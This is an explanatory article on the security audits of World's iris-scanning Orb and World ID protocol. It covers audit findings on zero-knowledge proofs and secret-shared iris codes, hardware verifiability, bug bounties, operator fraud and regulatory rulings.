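When World changes how it computes iris codes, it needs new codes from existing users. Under personal custody, World doesn't have their images, so the user's phone computes the new code from the stored image and sends it to World with a proof that it did so correctly. World's server can check the proof without seeing the image. The user may want to cheat, so the security of this process depends on how strict that check is.

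Least Authority's review in late 2024 found that the server never checked that a proof was complete. For example, a user could leave out the part showing that the iris code consisted only of zeros and ones, and the server would accept the rest. The auditors rated this critical. Modulus Labs, which wrote the software, made the server compare each proof with the server's own description of what the proof should contain.

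The server also applied the same test to both eyes, so a user could submit the proof for one eye twice. The fix uses digital signatures to tie each proof to the right image, but the code under review did not check the signatures. The developers had left this to another part of World's system. The auditors assumed that part checked them correctly and marked the issue resolved.

#### Six critical flaws

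World then wanted to stop its servers from seeing even the new iris code. The phone would split the code into shares, send one to each of the three servers, and prove that it had split the code correctly. Two researchers reviewed this addition over two weeks in January 2025. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists nine issues, six of them critical.

| Critical flaw | Consequence | Repair |
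|---|---|---|
| Software mishandled negative numbers | Wrong shares for almost every user | Convert the numbers first |
| No limit on the size of the slope | One person could probably sign up repeatedly | Add a limit |
| Server took its security settings from the user's proof | User could choose weak settings and forge proofs | Fix the settings in advance |
| Server let the user choose numbers that lock in the data | User could change the data afterwards | Fix the numbers in advance |
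| Server did not compare slopes between shares | One person could sign up repeatedly | Compare them |
| Server did not check that both proofs concerned the same iris code | One person could sign up repeatedly | Compare them |

The earlier straight-line example shows how a user could exploit the unchecked slopes to get past the uniqueness check. The secret is again 7. A dishonest user gives the first server 10, a share from a line with slope 3, and the second server 17, a share from a line with slope 5. Each share looks fine on its own, but the line through both rises by 7 with each step, so it starts at 3. The servers search for a person whose code is 3, find nobody, and accept the user as new. The user can repeat the trick with other slopes.

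The last flaw in the table was even simpler to exploit. A user could prove that one iris code came from their own eye and then send the servers shares of a random code.

World had fixed the flaw involving the user's choice of numbers before the audit, and by 7 March 2025 the auditors had marked all nine issues resolved. The audited system was unfinished, and a single test program both made and checked the proofs. It is therefore less likely that anyone could have exploited the flaws, but the auditors also did not see the final version. They asked for another full audit once World had finished the checking software and connected it to the rest of its system.

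The auditors worried that a server might learn something about an iris code from statistical patterns in its shares, partly because each piece of the code can take only three values. They found no working attack and called their analysis preliminary. If the slopes are truly random and each is used only once, a single share should reveal nothing, whatever the patterns in the data. But the software they first reviewed had reused another random value as the slope, which World later corrected. World left two suggestions unresolved. It did not change the underlying design, citing earlier decisions and performance, and it did not yet prevent the phone from splitting the same iris code more than once, which could give an attacker more data.

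### World ID 4.0

None of the eleven confirmed reviews covers World ID 4.0 as a whole. The closest in time is Least Authority's review of the Tools for Humanity ZK Prover, completed the month after version 4.0 came out. The announcement does not summarise the findings.

Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026), written for another client, TACEO, is probably relevant too. TACEO is an Austrian cryptography company that worked with World on iris-code matching. It also develops a service for computing nullifiers, the numbers that stop a person from using a World ID twice for the same purpose. The phone computes these alone in the original design, but in TACEO's design it needs help from several servers, which share a secret key and cannot see the data they help process. The report covers the service's circuits, which set the rules its proofs must satisfy.

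The evidence that World uses this code is circumstantial. TACEO commissioned the review for an upgrade of its own network, and Least Authority finished the review in January 2026, three months before World released a version with a new kind of nullifier. If World uses the circuits, it has probably followed one old recommendation but not another. The circuits use Poseidon2, a newer hash function that the auditors had pointed to in 2023, but they also use BabyJubJub, a curve designed to work inside BN254 proofs.

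The auditors found four medium-severity and two low-severity issues, all of which TACEO fixed. Three were in an alternative key-generation method that TACEO was not deploying. In one of these, a multiplication routine sometimes started from the number 8 instead of the number it was supposed to multiply. It would then calculate 5 times 6 as 42, and the proof would still have passed.

A companion review, Least Authority's *OPRF Noir Circuits* (2026), covers circuits written in a different programming language, Noir. The first of the five issues it lists is "nullifier malleability", which generally means that someone can turn one valid nullifier into another. A voter who could do that could vote twice. It is unclear whether World uses the Noir circuits.

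Like World's phone proofs, TACEO's circuits depend heavily on the verifier, the software that checks the proofs. The circuits leave out several tests to save computing time and rely on the verifier to perform them. The verifier was outside the audit's scope. The auditors wrote that they could not list every test it must perform, and they recommended a separate review.

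## What the audits leave open, and whether outsiders can check it

World has published much of its code and many of its hardware designs, so outsiders can study some of what the auditors skipped. But they can't confirm that the Orb in front of them runs the published code.

### What World has published and what it withholds

Tools for Humanity began by releasing engineering files for the Orb's hardware in 2023. Its *orb hardware* gave the goals as transparency and, "eventually, the ability to verify our claims". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that the licence let people read the files but restricted copying for four years and banned uses such as mass surveillance. The company withheld the parts most critical to security, including the tamper detection, according to WorldDAO's *Hardware*, a copy of another whitepaper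 chapter.

The company's engineers work in Altium, a design program that requires a paid licence even to view files. They now host the designs of the latest Orb on Allspice, where anyone can open them in a browser. Those files date from September 2025 and were still public in October 2026.

World released the software that computes iris codes in late 2023 and the Orb's main program in March 2024. The main parts still closed then were World's phone app and the uniqueness check, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*. World has since released code for matching iris codes on several servers. In April 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* reported that World was open-sourcing the upgraded World ID protocol.

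Tools for Humanity still describes only "much of" the Orb as open source in Tools for Humanity's *About the Orb*. An undated page for developers, Worldcoin's *How we do open source*, lists the most notable private repositories. They contain:

- the up-to-date version of the Orb's main program;
- the parts of the other software and firmware that deal with fraud;
- code for TrustZone, the protected part of the processor;
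- the tools that assemble the complete operating system;
- the program that installs updates, and another that checks whether an updated Orb has started properly.

World says it keeps code private when the code detects fraud or uses other companies' software that World has no licence to publish. The first reason is a good one, because someone with the exact software that tells live eyes from fakes could try thousands of fakes at home and take only the best one to an Orb. Buterin makes a similar point about open-source AI models, but adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether a secret model contains a backdoor. Secrecy also hides how the Orb rejects fake eyes, an ability that no published audit has tested.

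Neither reason clearly applies to the update programs or the TrustZone code. World said it planned to publish all of these, and some may be public by now. The update program matters most for security.

Developers make the public copy of the main program by deleting the fraud-related code from the private version by hand, so the public copy lags behind. It also lacks the record of earlier changes. Czarnota and colleagues identified the code they audited by its fingerprint, but someone with only the public copy can't use that fingerprint to find the same version. Outsiders can therefore read code similar to what the auditors read, but they can't tell exactly how it differs.

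### Checking a working Orb

To know what an Orb will do with their eye images before looking into it, a person would need to rebuild the Orb's software from source, compare the result with what is installed, and make sure that the hardware is genuine. Outsiders can now compile some of the software and study the circuit designs, but World has published no way for the public to do the rest.

#### Rebuilding the software

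Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, for example because the compiler records the time. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. Outsiders could then compare their file with the official one, and any difference would be a warning sign.

World's whitepaper lists reproducible builds as a research project. Worldcoin's *orb firmware* has public instructions for compiling the microcontroller software, but nobody can rebuild a whole Orb image while some of its source code is private. World also suggested building each release in public and publishing the logs. This would let people trace a source code change to a release, but they would still have to trust the computer that built it.

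A more promising idea in the same chapter is to put closed components in a software "jail". The secret fraud detector would receive eye images but have no way to save or send them. Outsiders could then check the privacy claim by examining the jail, without seeing the detector, though they would not learn how well the detector works.

#### Reading what is installed

Trail of Bits could log in to its two test Orbs and inspect them. Members of the public can't, and giving them a login would create a new way to attack the device. World considered adding a port that lets people read the Orb's memory without changing it, but had not yet confirmed that this would be safe. The latest Orb has a debug port in its battery compartment, but Tools for Humanity describes it as a connection for Orbs installed in a fixed place and does not mention using it to check software.

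Reading the Orb's memory would not prove which software it runs either. World gives the example of an Orb with a second, hidden memory chip. The inspector reads the clean chip while the Orb starts from the hidden one.

#### Asking the Orb to identify itself

World's whitepaper also describes how a phone could check an Orb by attestation. The phone sends the Orb a random number, the Orb signs it, and the phone looks up the Orb's public key in a registry of approved devices. The number has to be new each time, or a fake Orb could replay an old response. A genuine Orb can sign with two keys, one in the secure element and one derived from secrets burned permanently into the main processor. The phone could also query the protected part of the processor for the software version it has authorised.

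This would make counterfeiting much harder. But World acknowledges that the user would still have to trust several parties:

- the manufacturer, to install the keys properly;
- Nvidia, which makes the main processor;
- the maker of the secure element;
- the developers of the protected software, to have made no serious mistakes;
- the World Foundation, not to approve malicious software.

The last of these is the biggest problem for anyone who distrusts World itself. If the Foundation approved a malicious version, the Orb would still pass the check, because it would be running approved software.

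The whitepaper presents the phone check as a possible first step. Tools for Humanity's documentation for the current Orb names the secure element, an NXP SE050, but describes no check that users can run.

According to the same chapter, Tools for Humanity used Teleport, a remote access program, to repair Orbs that had stopped working. This is hard to reconcile with the company's statement to its auditors that ordinary production Orbs do not allow logins, though the two accounts may refer to different versions or kinds of access. Either way, an outside check would have to cover what staff can do to an Orb remotely after it has started with approved software.

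#### Opening the device

Inspectors could open an Orb and compare its circuit boards with the published designs. However, a separate microcontroller with its own backup battery is meant to erase the Orb's keys if it detects an intrusion, and the Orb would then need new keys before it could sign anyone up. Inspecting every Orb this way is impractical, so World suggests opening a random sample.

Inspectors would have to open a fairly large sample of Orbs to detect tampering. If 1% of a big fleet had been tampered with, opening 50 randomly chosen Orbs would give them only about a 40% chance of finding an altered one. They would need to open about 300 for a 95% chance. Comparing circuit boards also does not show what is inside the chips.

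### Buterin's hardware objection

Buterin's main worry about the Orb is that outsiders cannot verify that its maker built it correctly. Even if the software were perfect, he argues, the Foundation could put a backdoor in the hardware and create as many fake humans as it liked. Letting other companies make Orbs would reduce dependence on Tools for Humanity, but a single malicious or hacked manufacturer could do the same.

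This objection would still apply to a much broader audit than the one Trail of Bits carried out, because even if auditors took a test Orb apart and found nothing wrong, the next Orb made could be different.

World acknowledges that no hardware is provably secure and writes that the protocol should not depend on perfect hardware. Its answer is to look for bad Orbs after they are in use and limit the damage. One proposal is to send people to check that each registered Orb exists and is where its operator claims. Buterin compares such a system to international nuclear inspections and thinks even a very imperfect version could greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs.

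World would also like to be able to trace each World ID, if necessary, to the Orb that issued it. If an Orb turned out to be bad, the network could cancel the World IDs it had issued, and any real people affected could sign up again elsewhere. Buterin recommends the same safeguard in almost the same words.

Another proposal is to pay randomly chosen users to verify again at a different Orb. Suppose 60 out of 100 invited users normally come back. If half of the World IDs from one Orb belong to nobody, only about 30 out of 100 will come back, and the low return rate will reveal that the Orb issued fake IDs. This check would not catch fraudsters who hire real people to sign up, which Buterin considered the cheaper method in 2023.

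These measures are aimed mainly at fake humans and do much less to protect privacy. An Orb with a hidden part that copied users' eye images would still be in the right place, and its users would still be real people who could all verify again. Only inspecting the hardware or catching the data as it left the Orb would expose the copying.

World wrote in one chapter that outside organisations already audited its operations, but it did not name them or give their results there. It also wrote that a public list of Orbs, with their locations and numbers of sign-ups, "could" exist.

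### Who chooses the tests

A client that helps choose which parts and version of its system are audited could steer the auditors away from weak spots, though there is no evidence that World did so. The exclusions are still a problem if nobody examines those parts later.

*The Orb's Eye*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, calls for mandatory, periodic attempts to break into the Orb's infrastructure, including its hardware and firmware. This would help with both problems, because World could not decline the tests and testers would return as the system changed. The article also asks for cryptographic proofs that biometric data has been deleted. These are hard to provide because an Orb can sign a statement that it ran a deletion program, but no signature can prove that no other copy exists.

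Buterin wants the community to demand outside audits, and even software written by third parties. World's whitepaper suggests requiring developers to commission and publish audits of hardware and firmware, which would meet part of what he wants. World has not yet published such an audit of the hardware.

World's defenders can cite a session at the 2023 Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, as evidence of its openness to criticism. Speakers explained the Orb's defences and invited the audience to suggest ways around them. The organisers' page for the session, CCC's *Hacking the Orb*, says that someone who got inside one Orb could generate fake sign-ups and later collect cryptocurrency for them.

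#### The bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws. Unlike an audit, it has no fixed end date, and participants can test new versions as they come out. World began with a private programme on the platform HackerOne and later opened one to the public. Tools for Humanity runs the public programme, whose scope includes the published hardware designs. People can also report flaws by email, but only reports through HackerOne can earn money.

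The company's hardware documentation explains how to report a flaw but gives no results, such as the number of valid reports or the amounts paid. Without those figures, the bounty programme's existence is weak evidence that the Orb is secure. A lack of serious reports could mean that the product is good, that the rewards are too low or that few people have looked.

Hardware researchers also need Orbs to test. The whitepaper lists selling Orbs without working keys as a future step, which would let people experiment without being able to issue World IDs. It also proposes paying a bounty for every new way to fool the Orb with a fake eye. That bounty would address the largest gap in the published audits if World also published the results.

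### Operators and account sellers

Orb operators run the sign-up sites and earn money for each person they sign up. In 2023, TechCrunch reported that password-stealing malware had infected some operators' devices, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin nears $100M funding round amid security concerns*. TechCrunch's sources had seen the login details of at least seven operators for sale or on display on the dark web within six months. The operators' app did not require a second form of identification, so a stolen password might have been enough to get into the dashboard they used to manage their Orbs.

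World replied that the incident had exposed no personal data and that operators could not access personal data on the devices. Czarnota and colleagues' findings that August about stored images partly support this, but the team did not examine the operators' app or what a thief could do with it. The researchers who reported the malware thought the operators had probably downloaded it by accident, so the episode looks more like ordinary poor security than an attack on World.

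In August 2023, the security firm CertiK disclosed a different weakness, a flaw in the application process that could have let someone become an Orb operator without passing World's identity checks. World fixed it. A review of the Orb's own code would not have found the flaw, because the Orb would have worked as designed for an operator who had not been vetted.

Fraud at the sign-up sites can also happen without hacking. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that reportedly took that amount in World's tokens. DL News reported that authorities in Singapore had warned people against trading World accounts. If someone signs up honestly and then sells the account, the buyer can vote twice and still pass every cryptographic check.

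Buterin's remedy is to let people sign up again and cancel their old World ID. Buyers would then have little reason to pay, because the seller could take the identity back at any time. This works only if sellers know about the option and can easily reach an Orb. It also does not stop people from renting out an identity for a single vote.

### What regulators ask

Regulators mostly ask whether World may collect the data at all, whether people freely agreed, and whether they can have it deleted. An auditor can confirm that the Orb encrypts an image, but that doesn't show whether the person understood what they were signing.

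In December 2024, Bavaria's data protection authority, which leads the supervision of World in the EU, ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complies with EU law. The authority also required explicit consent for some uses of the data and ordered World to delete certain records it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its newer technology makes the data anonymous, in which case EU data protection law would not apply to it.

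The dispute over whether the data is personal depends partly on facts that auditors have examined. Splitting iris codes into shares supports World's argument, but the servers use the shares together to recognise people who return, and two operators could still pool their shares to reconstruct a code. Whether that possibility is realistic enough to make the data personal is a legal question.

Deleting iris codes also conflicts with the uniqueness check. If World erases all trace of someone's code, that person can sign up again. Auditors can test whether World's deletion function works, but a court or regulator has to decide when World must delete a code.

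Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that World had collected biometric data without adequately assessing the risks and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. It ordered World to delete the data within seven days, under the supervision of the country's data protection commissioner. The main problem with consent was the payment, which is not part of the Orb's software.

DL News also reported allegations that World had scanned minors without their parents' consent, and reported that Hong Kong's privacy regulator had raided six World sites in January 2024. World says its technology complies with the relevant laws. The Orb audit does not show whether children were scanned. The sign-up message that Czarnota and colleagues traced did not include the user's age, so keeping children out would have depended on other checks, such as ones in the app or by the operator.

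Aaron Martin, an academic who studies digital identity, says in UVA School of Data Science's *Aaron Martin on Digital Identity, the Orb, and the Future* that he expects regulators to keep resisting. He also worries about what happens if they fail and people come to need a private company's technology to prove they are human. Better audits would not remove that concern, and could strengthen it by making other organisations more willing to require a World ID.
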